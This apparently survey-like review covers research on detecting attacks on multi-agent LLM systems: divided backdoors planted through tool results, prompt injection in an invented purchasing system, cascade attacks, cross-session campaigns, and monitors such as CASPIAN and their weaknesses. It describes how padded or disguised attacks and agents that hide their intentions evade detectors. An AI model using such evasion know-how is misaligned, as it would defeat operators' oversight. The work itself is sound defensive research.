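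The researchers recorded 2,082 runs using five models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The runs averaged 14 steps. In 1,101 runs, no fragment entered the agents' memory. Fragments entered in the other 981, and the attack succeeded in 428 of these. In the remaining 553, the outside program could not rebuild or run the payload. Success rates ranged from 14.5% with Qwen2.5 7B to 72.1% with Gemma 4 26B.

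The main detector calculates statistics from the text of the run so far, such as how random the characters look. A model made of many small decision trees then uses these statistics to estimate the probability that the run is unsafe. The detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. It almost never raised an alarm before the first fragment arrived, so it detected attacks already under way rather than predicting them.

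The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without a fragment but 27.6% over all 1,654 runs counted as safe. The difference comes from 553 failed attacks, which the researchers counted as safe because no damage occurred. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of these attacks. Most security teams would want to know about them, so 27.6% overstates the number of useless alarms. But a team cannot rely on this detector to predict whether an attack will succeed.

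Training the detector on partial runs moved its typical first alarm from step 8 to step 1. An earlier version, which learned only from complete runs, caught 99.1% of successful attacks at its most sensitive setting, with a median of only five steps left. At its strictest setting, it caught 86.0%, with a median of three steps left.

### One observation or the whole run

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested whether the detector succeeds by combining evidence from several agents. They built a second detector that reads only the latest tool result. They also replaced the encrypted fragments in the recorded runs with ordinary English words that encode the same content, without running the agents again. They tested each detector with and without information about the length of the tool results.

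The table shows the share of the 428 successful attacks that each detector caught, with thresholds set to give false alarms on about 1% of runs without a fragment.

| Planted text | Length available? | Reading the run so far | Reading only the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

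When the fragments were encrypted, a detector that read a single tool result did about as well as one that read the whole run, because encrypted text looks very different from weather data or a salary table. When the fragments were ordinary words, the single-result detector did better as long as it had the length of the result, because the planted text made results longer. Reading earlier steps gave a clear advantage only when neither encrypted text nor length was available as a cue, and even then the detector missed more than half the attacks.

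That advantage also varied between environments. With length excluded, reading the run so far worked better than checking each step for all five models in the database environment, but worse for four of the five with the weather, news and geography tools. This attack is therefore weak evidence that monitoring a whole run beats checking each step. Although no single result contained the full payload, a monitor could detect that someone was planting one without seeing all of it.

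### Detectors that do not transfer

General-purpose safety detectors did badly on the encrypted attacks. Fernandez Arias and colleagues asked two language models to judge whether each run was safe. Qwen2.5 7B caught 1.2% of the successful attacks. Llama 3.2 3B caught 56%, but 81% of its alarms were false. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognize unsafe agent behavior, flagged 92% of all runs, including most of the safe ones. All three were less accurate than simply labeling every run safe. A frontier model might do better than the two small language models, but the agents' actions and reasoning remained normal, so there was little bad behavior to detect.

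Detectors trained on clean runs to flag anything unusual also failed, partly because they averaged statistics over the whole run, while an attack fragment stands out in only one or two steps.

Even the successful detector did not transfer reliably. When the researchers trained a version on the weather, news and geography tools and tested it on the database tools, it caught no attacks. Its AUROC was still 0.86, so it usually gave attacks higher scores than safe runs. It failed because the threshold that suited one environment was wrong for the other. A company moving such a detector to new tools would have to set the threshold again, using harmless runs from the new environment and preferably some attacks.

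A language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the raw text of the runs did better on the same transfer, with an F1 score of 0.53. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and ranges from 0 to 1.) In the opposite direction, the model scored 0.64 and the simpler detector 0.65, so fine-tuning gave no advantage.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a similar problem across two public benchmarks of attacks on agents, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. Every detector they trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One detector, which judged runs by the words they contained, scored 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. It had probably learned how each benchmark's designers wrote their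 examples, since five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in no harmless run.

Length is an especially unreliable cue, because the attacker can change it. Planted text made tool results longer in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' runs, but the attacked runs in AgentDrift had shorter results. When Abbasi and colleagues padded the planted text in AgentDrift, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent.

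A monitor called AlignmentCheck worked on both of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks without training on either. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, and it scored about 0.93 on AgentDojo. This is consistent with the failure of general detectors against the divided backdoor, because the attacks differ. A successful attack in AgentDojo makes the agent do something the user did not ask for, whereas in the backdoor attack the agents do exactly what the user asked while their tools slip extra text into memory.

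### When attacks are rare

About one run in five in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' data is a successful attack. The share would usually be far smaller in a real company. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and 1 run in 1,000 is attacked. A detector with a 99.5% detection rate flags 99.5 of the 100 attacks on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, it also flags about 1,099 of the 99,900 harmless runs, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

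In general, if a share π of runs is attacked, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the share of alarms that are real (the *precision*) is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Catching the last 0.5% of attacks would barely change the result. To make half the alarms real, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 1.1% to about 0.1%. The 1,101 runs without a fragment are too few to show that a detector has a rate that low. Even if it raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

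The problem is much older than AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that flags all 20 must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false.

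This problem often doesn't show up in tests of agent detectors because so many of the test cases are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and that no evaluation varied that share. When 2% of runs in their experiments were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 raised about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

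Precision also depended on the type of harmless runs included. It was 11.7% with ordinary harmless runs but 3.9% with harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. A company whose normal work looks suspicious, such as one that often changes suppliers' bank details, should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about detectors of ordinary failures. In its tests, 87% of runs failed and nearly all alarms were correct. But for a detector that catches 63% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the paper calculates that 25% of alarms would be correct if one run in twenty fails, and 6% if one in a hundred does.

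A detector with low precision can still be useful. If the company in the example completes 1,000 runs a day, the detector raises about 12 alarms, one of which is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff can check them all in an hour. At 100,000 runs a day, checking every alarm would take about 100 hours.

### Stopping the run before the final step

The twelve remaining steps help only if someone or something can stop the attack in that time. In Fernandez Arias and colleagues' system, the damage happens when the outside program receives the agents' memory after the run. They assume that a trusted gate, which the attacker cannot alter, controls whether that memory reaches the program. They measured the timing on recorded runs and did not test a gate on live ones.

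In the invented purchasing system, an alarm on Monday could likewise prevent Wednesday's payment if a separate control can hold the money. If the only control is the payment agent, the payment will go through because that agent trusts the altered supplier record.

If the gate cancels every flagged run, the company in the example loses about eleven harmless runs a day to stop one attack. Holding the results of flagged runs until someone has checked them would only delay the harmless ones.

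Raghav's experiment shows how much detection a defender may have to give up to avoid unnecessary stops. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless replies, the detector caught 82% of the replies that revealed the secret. When Raghav raised the threshold until about 5% of harmless episodes had an alarm, the detector caught 26% of the episodes in which the secret leaked. Requiring a second check of the same text to agree did not help. The best pair of checks caught 9 of the 38 leaks, while the detector alone caught 10.

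A gate after the run also can't stop an attack that finishes during the run. Fernandez Arias and colleagues replaced the encrypted fragments with ordinary words and stopped the detector trained on complete runs from using length. At its most sensitive setting, the detector still flagged 98.6% of successful attacks before the run ended, but only 22.3% before the fourth fragment arrived. If the payload could run as soon as it was complete, more than three quarters of these attacks would succeed before any alarm.

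## Can monitoring the influence between agents reveal a spreading attack?

In a *cascade attack*, an attacker's influence enters at one agent, spreads to others, and strengthens as they act on what they receive. Each message may look ordinary, but the pattern of which agents affect which others changes as the attack spreads. The monitoring system CASPIAN looks for that change. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) report that the system caught 87% of attacks in one test and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. The best competing detector caught 71%, and only after the run had ended. But the test included only 169 harmless scenarios, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

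### What each kind of detector reads

A *message filter* examines one message at a time for text that resembles an attack. In the invented purchasing system, a filter might catch the instruction in the supplier's email. If it doesn't, the filter is unlikely to catch the attack later, because the email agent's note in shared memory contains only a plausible account number. Some filters instead measure *perplexity*, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. They can flag gibberish but not false information written fluently.

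An *AI judge* is a language model that reads part or all of a run and decides whether it looks like an attack. A judge that reads one turn at a time has nearly the same blind spot as a filter. One that reads the last ten turns could connect Monday's email with the database update two minutes later, but probably not with Wednesday's payment. A judge that reads the full trace has the most evidence but decides only after the run, when the money may be gone. Judges are also expensive. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors and found that those built on language models cost about a hundred times as much as conventional ones.

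A *graph-based detector* represents the system as a network, with agents as nodes and a link wherever one agent sends messages to another. It turns each agent's message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A neural network then adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents it communicates with, and the detector scores how much each agent stands out. In the defenses that *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes, the system then excludes flagged agents from later rounds so they cannot influence the others.

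Three graph-based detectors appear in most comparisons. According to *SAIGuard* (2026), G-Safeguard learns from examples with labeled harmful agents, whereas BlindGuard learns from normal runs. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) explains that GUARDIAN follows the network over several rounds, compresses the data and tries to reconstruct the original. It flags the agents and links that it reconstructs badly. All three detectors work mainly from messages, so they may miss an attack that travels through shared memory or a tool result.

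An *influence monitor* such as CASPIAN measures how much each agent's activity changes what the others do. CASPIAN covers four channels (messages, memory, tools and execution), so it needs records of all four. It needs no training or examples of attacks.

### How CASPIAN estimates influence

*Conditional transfer entropy* measures how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behavior, beyond what can be predicted from the second agent's own past. If the database agent updates supplier records every morning, its past is enough to predict this morning's update, so the update is no sign that another agent influenced it. But if the agent departs from its routine whenever the email agent writes a note, the notes help predict what it will do.

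For a sender i, a receiver j and one channel, CASPIAN's influence score at turn t is

aᵢⱼ(t) = I(uᵢ(t); vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t − 1)) = H(vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t − 1)) − H(vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t − 1), uᵢ(t))

Here u describes what the sender does, v describes what the receiver does, h summarizes the receiver's history up to the previous turn, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose the receiver's history leaves two actions equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the sender's message always makes one of them 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the influence is 0.53 bits.

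Calculating this exactly for long texts would be slow and unreliable, so CASPIAN approximates it. It turns messages, memory entries and tool results into short lists of numbers. For the execution channel, it uses measurements such as response time, tokens used and errors. It represents the history as a running average that gives recent turns more weight. CASPIAN then uses correlations to estimate how much of the receiver's behavior the sender explains beyond what the history explains. This requires no extra calls to a language model.

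The scores for each channel form a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the influence of agent i on agent j. CASPIAN combines the four matrices into one and tracks how it changes from turn to turn.

### A three-agent example

Suppose agent 1 influences agent 2, and agent 2 influences agent 3. Between one turn and the next, the first link rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. CASPIAN normally rescales the matrix to account for how connected each agent is, but this example skips that step.

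CASPIAN summarizes the matrix by its two largest *singular values*, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strengths of the two strongest independent patterns of influence. In a chain like this one, each link is a separate pattern, so the singular values equal the strengths of the links. The *spectral gap*, g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁, is near 1 when one pattern dominates and near 0 when the second is almost as strong.

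| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Link from agent 1 to agent 2 (λ₁) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Link from agent 2 to agent 3 (λ₂) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total influence, λ₁ + λ₂ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Spectral gap | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The *watch condition* requires total influence to grow, the gap to shrink, and λ₁ to rise. All three hold here, as total influence has grown 1.5 times, the gap has fallen from 0.75 to 0.33, and λ₁ has risen from 0.8 to 0.9. The reasoning is that a busy but healthy team may show more influence overall, whereas in a cascade the separate patterns also strengthen together.

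CASPIAN can confirm the attack at once if two more conditions hold. One is a sign of wider change, either a *phase shift* (a large relative change in λ₂/λ₁) or influence spread over several channels. Influence split evenly between two of the four channels is just enough to count as spread. In the example, λ₂/λ₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.67, which counts as a phase shift.

The other condition is the *weakest-link test*, which checks that a strong route for the attack exists. A route is only as strong as its weakest link, so the route from agent 1 to agent 3 has strength 0.6. CASPIAN compares this with an average of all links that gives strong links more weight:

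(0.9² + 0.6²) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.78

Since 0.6 is below 0.78, the test fails and CASPIAN waits for more evidence. The wait lasts 1/g turns, rounded up, so a smaller gap means a longer wait. Here g is 0.33, so the window is three turns, including the one that triggered the watch condition. CASPIAN raises an alarm at the end of the window if the watch condition held for at least half of those turns and at least one of them showed a phase shift or a spread over channels.

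If the links rise again to 0.95 and 0.7 on the next turn, the watch condition holds for a second time, and two turns out of three are enough for an alarm. But if the links stay at 0.9 and 0.6, total influence stops growing, the condition holds only once, and CASPIAN discards the case. An attack that jumps to a high level and stays there could therefore escape this rule unless it passes the weakest-link test at the start.

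### What the test found

Venkatesh and colleagues used 727 scenarios from two public benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. They ran every scenario on four frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 traces. The agents in the main experiments ran on GPT-5.4.

The table shows results on AutoGen. The first column of figures gives the share of attacks caught with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless traces. The second gives the share caught within five turns.

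| Detector | What it reads | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One message | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | One message | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| PromptArmor | One message | 36.1% | 25.1% |
| AI judge | One turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| AI judge | Last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| AI judge | Full trace | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| G-Safeguard | Messages and links | 61.6% | 48.2% |
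| GUARDIAN | Messages and links | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| BlindGuard | Messages and links | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | Influence over four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% |

Judges improved steadily as they read more of the trace. The judge that read the full trace caught more attacks than any graph-based detector, but the graph-based detectors could raise an alarm during the run.

The two columns describe different alarms. For the first, the researchers scored each complete trace by the strongest evidence in it, then set a threshold. For the second, they used CASPIAN's live alarm, but they do not report its false-alarm rate. The results therefore do not show that CASPIAN would catch 79% of attacks within five turns with a 5% false-alarm rate.

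The share of attacks caught within five turns varied by framework and type of attack, from 63% for one group of attacks on MetaGPT to 83% for another on AutoGen. CASPIAN's AUROC on AutoGen also varied with the model behind the agents, from 0.861 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.949 with a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The monitoring added 0.08 to 0.29 seconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds.

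The spectral gap behaved as the theory predicts. It stayed high in harmless runs and fell after an attack, by 59% to 85% on average depending on the type of attack. When an attack failed, the gap dipped and recovered within a few turns.

### Where the advantage comes from

The researchers also removed parts of CASPIAN to measure what each contributes. These figures are averages over both benchmarks and all four frameworks.

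| Version | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CASPIAN | 0.906 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Messages only | 0.806 | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| Messages, memory and tools | 0.883 | 75.3% | 71.2% |
| Text similarity in place of influence | 0.748 | 53.4% | 57.5% |
| Ignoring the receiver's history | 0.797 | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Largest singular value only | 0.827 | 61.0% | 63.6% |
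| No weakest-link test | 0.891 | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| Fixed window of five turns | 0.889 | 76.7% | 70.7% |

With messages alone, CASPIAN caught 61% of attacks, about the same as the graph-based detectors, which caught 58% to 65% on the two frameworks where the researchers tested them. Much of its advantage may therefore come from having more records to work with. A fairer comparison would also give the graph-based detectors data from memory, tools and execution. Either way, the result matters to companies choosing what to record, because a monitor that reads only messages misses many attacks that a broader one would catch.

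How CASPIAN uses the data also affects detection. Two agents working on the same task often write similar text without influencing each other, which may be why text similarity did so badly. Accounting for the receiver's history raised detection from 60% to 79%. The weakest-link test made almost no difference to early detection but raised detection at a 5% false-alarm rate by 7.5 percentage points.

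### Naming the agents responsible

After an alarm, CASPIAN uses the same matrices to suggest which agents to investigate. The *origin* is the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the watch condition first held. The *bridge* passes influence on, so CASPIAN multiplies the influence each agent receives by the influence it sends and picks the agent with the highest score. In the three-agent example, agent 1 is the origin. Agent 2 is the bridge, with a score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The other two score 0 because agent 1 receives nothing and agent 3 sends nothing. The *amplifier* is the agent that sends the most influence relative to what it receives.

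The table shows the share of cascades in which CASPIAN identified the right agent, for the frameworks where it did best and worst. When several agents fitted a role, the researchers counted any of them as correct.

| Role | AutoGen, TAMAS | LLM Debate, ACIArena |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 86.0% | 72.8% |
| Amplifier | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Bridge | 73.4% | 65.0% |
| All three | 50.9% | 32.6% |

Bridges are the hardest to identify because a busy coordinator also receives and sends a lot. On average, CASPIAN identified the agents 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the cascade began. That could be fast enough to isolate one during the attack, before any fuller tracing. But even in the best case, an operator who isolated the suspected origin would choose the wrong agent about one time in seven.

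These results cover only successful cascades and leave out MetaGPT, the framework where early detection was weakest. The researchers may also have calculated the figures for naming all three agents by multiplying the three separate accuracies, instead of counting the cases. In all six settings they report, the figure matches that product to within 0.1 percentage points (for example, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.509), and real errors would rarely be so independent.

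### Too few harmless runs

The 5% false-alarm rate on AutoGen corresponds to about 8 of 169 harmless traces. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. Venkatesh and colleagues give a range of 84.0% to 89.6% for the detection rate, but that range matches the uncertainty from the 558 attack traces alone, so it seems to leave out the uncertainty about where the threshold should be.

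Even an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would be too high for many companies. If 1 run in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 2% of CASPIAN's alarms would be real.

ACIArena's 69 harmless scenarios are ordinary math and coding tasks, which give agents little reason to change direction together. In a real company, news that a supplier had recalled a faulty part would rightly change what every agent does within minutes. CASPIAN measures how influence spreads, not whether it is legitimate, so it might mistake this change for an attack. It might also flag the cheating that spread through Vaid's groups without any attacker.

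*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which evaluates monitors for secret cooperation between agents, offers a better model for choosing harmless cases. Its tests include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and groups that openly favor one option because of its cost. A similar test for CASPIAN would include urgent but genuine changes of plan.

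The tests also used only eight distinct attacks. ACIArena combines these with different tasks to make 258 scenarios, and the researchers ran each scenario on four frameworks. CASPIAN was not trained on these attacks, so it could not have memorized their wording, as some detectors do. But the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle other kinds of attack.

### Discrepancies in the paper

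The paper's table comparing detectors lists CASPIAN's detection rate on LLM Debate as 84.2%, but its breakdown by attack type lists rates of 71.8% to 76.1%, which average about 74%. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it fits the overall average of 79.0%. In that case, CASPIAN's lead on LLM Debate is about 13 percentage points over BlindGuard, not 23, and about 5 over the full-trace judge.

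The published formulas also seem to differ from what the researchers ran. The rescaling step divides each link by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. The largest singular value of any matrix rescaled this way is 1, so the watch condition, which requires that value to rise, could almost never hold. In the three-agent example, both links would equal 1 before and after the attack, and CASPIAN would detect no change.

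The test for a phase shift has the opposite problem. It compares the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ with the fall in the gap, which equals the absolute rise in λ₂/λ₁. The relative change is that rise divided by a starting ratio below 1, so it is always larger. The test therefore passes whenever the gap shrinks, and the alternative test for spread over several channels can never affect an alarm. Yet when the researchers raised the threshold for channel spread from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of attacks caught within five turns fell from 75.2% to 71.0%.

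The weakest-link test also passes every time if read literally, because a single strong link counts as a route. The three-agent example avoids this problem by considering only the route from end to end, which is evidently what the researchers intended. The reported results may still be correct, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to work from the researchers' code.

### Influence that only looks causal

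CASPIAN's influence scores show that one agent's activity helps predict another's. Venkatesh and colleagues call this causal influence but say they mean it in a predictive sense. Suppose the email agent reads a supplier's message at 9:12 and a scheduling agent reads the same message at 9:14. Both change their behavior, so the first agent's activity helps predict the second's, even if they never communicate. Accounting for the scheduling agent's history does not correct for this, because the message is new to both. To find out whether one agent affected the other, an investigator would have to remove the first agent's output and run the system again.

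Independent research supports the general idea that influence between agents follows regular patterns. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) borrows a model from social science in which each person's opinion is a mix of their starting opinion and their neighbors' current ones. It reports that the model closely matches how multi-agent systems behave.

Some attacks involve no unusual influence. In the purchasing system, the false account number passes from the email agent to the coordinator and the database agent once, as a genuine one would, so an influence monitor would have no basis for distinguishing the two cases. It might also have little to measure in the divided backdoor that Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied, since the agents carried the fragments without acting on them.

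### Attackers who adapt

Venkatesh and colleagues did not test CASPIAN against attackers who try to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues found that two graph-based detectors, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, often failed when attackers made hostile messages resemble normal ones. In one experiment, agents answered 65% of multiple-choice questions correctly without an attack. These attacks reduced accuracy to 39% with no defense, 39% with G-Safeguard and 33% with GUARDIAN.

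Zhang and colleagues did better by using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which indicate its confidence. Withholding or discounting low-confidence messages kept accuracy at 53%. But this signal also faded as agents repeated one another's claims. It faded fastest in densely connected groups, which leaves their defenders very little time to act. Detection in these groups fell below the researchers' threshold in the first round, compared with the third in a chain.

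Agents can also cause harm while appearing to cooperate. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents that hide their intentions easily evade existing defenses. The paper's detector, AgentXposed, gives agents personality questionnaires, asks suspects further questions, and monitors behavior. In tests, it detected all six types of malicious agent with high accuracy. A questionnaire based on the six-trait HEXACO model worked better than ones based on the Big Five or Myers-Briggs.

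### How graph-based detectors do in outside tests

Yang and colleagues' review of multi-agent security cites CASPIAN, but outside researchers have so far tested only its competitors. Ma and colleagues had teams of agents solve escape rooms made of linked puzzles, so that a program could check every step. They tested whether detectors could find the agents' mistakes. About 20% of the 17,180 steps were wrong, and none of the errors came from an attacker.

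G-Safeguard reached an AUROC of 0.83 when trained on fully labeled data, and 0.80 when only 5% of the errors had labels. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that does not use the network of agents, scored higher with full labels, at 0.88. With no training examples, the best detectors were language models, which scored 0.54 to 0.60, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These low scores matter because companies rarely have labeled examples of attacks on their own systems.

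When one error led to others, detectors got better at finding errors in the middle of the chain but slightly worse at finding the first one. A monitor may therefore detect that a problem is spreading before it can locate the origin, which would especially hinder an operator trying to isolate the source.

The structure of a run may also be less informative than it seems, because a detector that appears to recognize a suspicious structure may only be recognizing long runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the failure of a coding agent's runs could be predicted. Adding information about how steps depended on one another raised AUROC by 0.147 after a simple adjustment for the size of the run, but the gain disappeared with a more flexible adjustment. In a second set of runs, from agents that used tools to help customers, a gain of about 0.045 remained under both adjustments.

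*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found a similar limit in the tool calls of single agents. A graph-based detector had an AUROC of 0.64 when it used only details such as tool names and response lengths, compared with 0.89 when it used the content of the calls. Simpler classifiers that ignored the graph reached 0.975. The way researchers divide their data can hide such weaknesses, as the detector without content seemed to score 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data.

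Results in new settings are mixed. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt BlindGuard for a recommendation system in which agents represent users and products. The rebuilt version moderately reduced the spread of an attack among the user agents in most settings. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that a graph-based detector trained on one operator's traffic does not work for another, and proposes that operators train a shared detector without exchanging their records.

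### Newer detectors

MAStitch combines judges at two levels. The first judge checks each agent's work separately against that agent's role, task and permitted tools. The second looks for patterns across the first judge's findings for all the agents. Either can raise an alarm, so the design covers both a single agent that behaves very strangely and several that each behave slightly strangely.

Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *MAStitch*, tested it on six kinds of threat, with 200 logs for each, half of them harmless. On average it caught 88% of the problems and raised false alarms on 7.8% of harmless logs, compared with 57% and 9.8% for an ordinary judge with a single prompt. The advantage was largest for attacks designed to exhaust the system or activate a backdoor.

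The ordinary judge still did better on two of the six threats, misinformation and poisoned memory. It also used far less computing, processing about 4,000 to 7,000 tokens per log, compared with about 26,000 to 76,000 for MAStitch. MAStitch's false-alarm rate varied widely, from zero for attacks that exhaust the system to 31% for insecure code. The paper does not compare MAStitch with CASPIAN or any graph-based detector, and the published figures cannot show which works best because the scenarios differ. The paper also notes that an attacker might influence the judges, because they are language models too.

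Other designs use different evidence. *Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MAScope, which joins separate operations by different agents into continuous sequences of behavior and checks those for attacks. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for compromised agents by examining their models' *activations*, the internal numbers a model calculates as it produces text. This could help when an agent's messages look normal, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't access its activations.

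## Can attacks on agents that never communicate be linked?

CASPIAN and the graph-based detectors look for signs that one agent affects another, and attacks on unconnected agents produce no such signs. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a comment for the agent that reviews a company's software, and later sends reworded versions to the customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent. A different team owns each agent. Each team's filter flags one odd request, the team closes the case as minor, and nobody learns that there were three such requests.

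Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, turn this problem into a task that researchers can measure. A program receives records of many *sessions*, each made up of a request to an agent and the tool calls that followed. It must estimate which sessions belong to the same *campaign*, a series of attacks by one attacker. The task has five conditions:

- One outside attacker is behind every session in a campaign.
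- The attacker delivers each attack separately, and the company's own systems do not carry it from one agent to another.
- The agents share no messages, memory or plans.
- The attacks arrive at different times, with unrelated work in between.
- All the sessions pass through a shared *gateway*, which records prompts, tool calls, their timing and whether they succeeded, but not what happens inside the agents.

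The second and third conditions rule out any method that follows influence through a system. Park and colleagues adapted MAScope, which joins different agents' operations into sequences, but it had nothing to join and its AUROC was 0.50. The last condition makes the task possible, and it is realistic for many companies, which already use gateways to keep logs and enforce limits. But an agent that reaches its tools by another route would not appear in the records.

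### What a gateway can compare

The program looks for three kinds of residue that an attacker might leave in separate sessions.

*Tool use* is the pattern of an agent's calls. The program counts every run of one, two or three consecutive calls, and records whether each call succeeded and what the agent tried after a failure. The agent makes these calls, not the attacker, but an instruction to find and send out a password file requires similar steps whichever agent receives it.

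*Timing* covers session length, the gaps between calls and the amount of data in each call. *Writing style* covers short sequences of characters in the prompt, which reflect habits of punctuation, spelling and phrasing.

For each kind of residue, the program calculates a similarity k between two sessions, which is 1 if their patterns match and 0 if they have nothing in common. The overall score is a weighted sum:

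K = 0.6 × k(tool use) + 0 × k(timing) + 0.4 × k(style)

Park and colleagues tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that grouped sessions most accurately, which was 0.6 for tool use, 0 for timing and 0.4 for style. Two sessions with similarities of 0.7 for tool use, 0.9 for timing and 0.5 for style therefore score 0.42 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.62.

### Results on simulated campaigns

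No public benchmark met all five conditions, so Park and colleagues built one with 2,000 sessions. Of these, 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% (300 sessions) belong to campaigns by 24 simulated attackers. The program's AUROC was 0.82, meaning a pair of sessions from the same campaign had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a pair from different campaigns.

| Residue compared | AUROC |
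|---|---|
| Timing only | 0.56 |
| Writing style only | 0.71 |
| Tool use only | 0.78 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.73 |
| Tool use and style, equally weighted | 0.83 |
| Tool use and style, chosen weights | 0.82 |

Including timing in an equal mix lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73. But the researchers' software generated the timing, so this result is weak evidence about whether real attackers have a recognizable rhythm. Weighting tool use and style equally worked as well as the chosen weights, so performance does not depend on careful tuning.

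Park and colleagues also adapted four detectors that judge single sessions, treating two sessions as related if a detector gave them similar danger scores. The AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, because two unrelated attacks can look equally dangerous, and a danger score leaves out most of the information that would identify the attacker.

Five AI judges did no better, scoring 0.50 to 0.51, but they were at a disadvantage because they read the sessions in 40 batches of 50. If the batches were random, two sessions from one campaign would land in the same batch only about 2.5% of the time, and a judge cannot link sessions that it never reads together. Park and colleagues accept that a judge may do better than their program when it can read all the sessions at once.

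A judge that reads every session together can still miss attacks. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested judges on attacks spread over many sessions, a tactic that at least one real espionage campaign has used. One judge read each session separately and another read the full log. Both detection rates fell by about half on a harder set of attacks with milder wording, although the log fitted easily within the model's context limit. A judge that received only the 50 most suspicious fragments performed well on both sets. The test was small, with 54 scenarios per set and one family of models. Azarafrooz also notes that separately harmless messages can form a prompt injection against the judge when they are joined in a log.

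### The attacker or the type of attack?

An AUROC of 0.82 overstates how well the program recognizes individual attackers. When Park and colleagues compared only attacks with the same kind of goal, the AUROC fell to 0.60. They rightly take this as evidence that the goal alone does not explain the result, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the program's success came from telling types of attack apart.

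Writing style caused a similar problem. In a separate test, each simulated attacker wrote in two styles, and several attackers shared each style. The program had to distinguish one attacker using two styles from two attackers using the same style. Its AUROC was again 0.60. Style alone scored 0.27, far below chance, because it linked different attackers who shared a style. Tool use alone scored 0.69, and scored the same when a different model generated the sessions. An analyst should therefore see the separate similarities as well as the total, and should distrust a link based on style.

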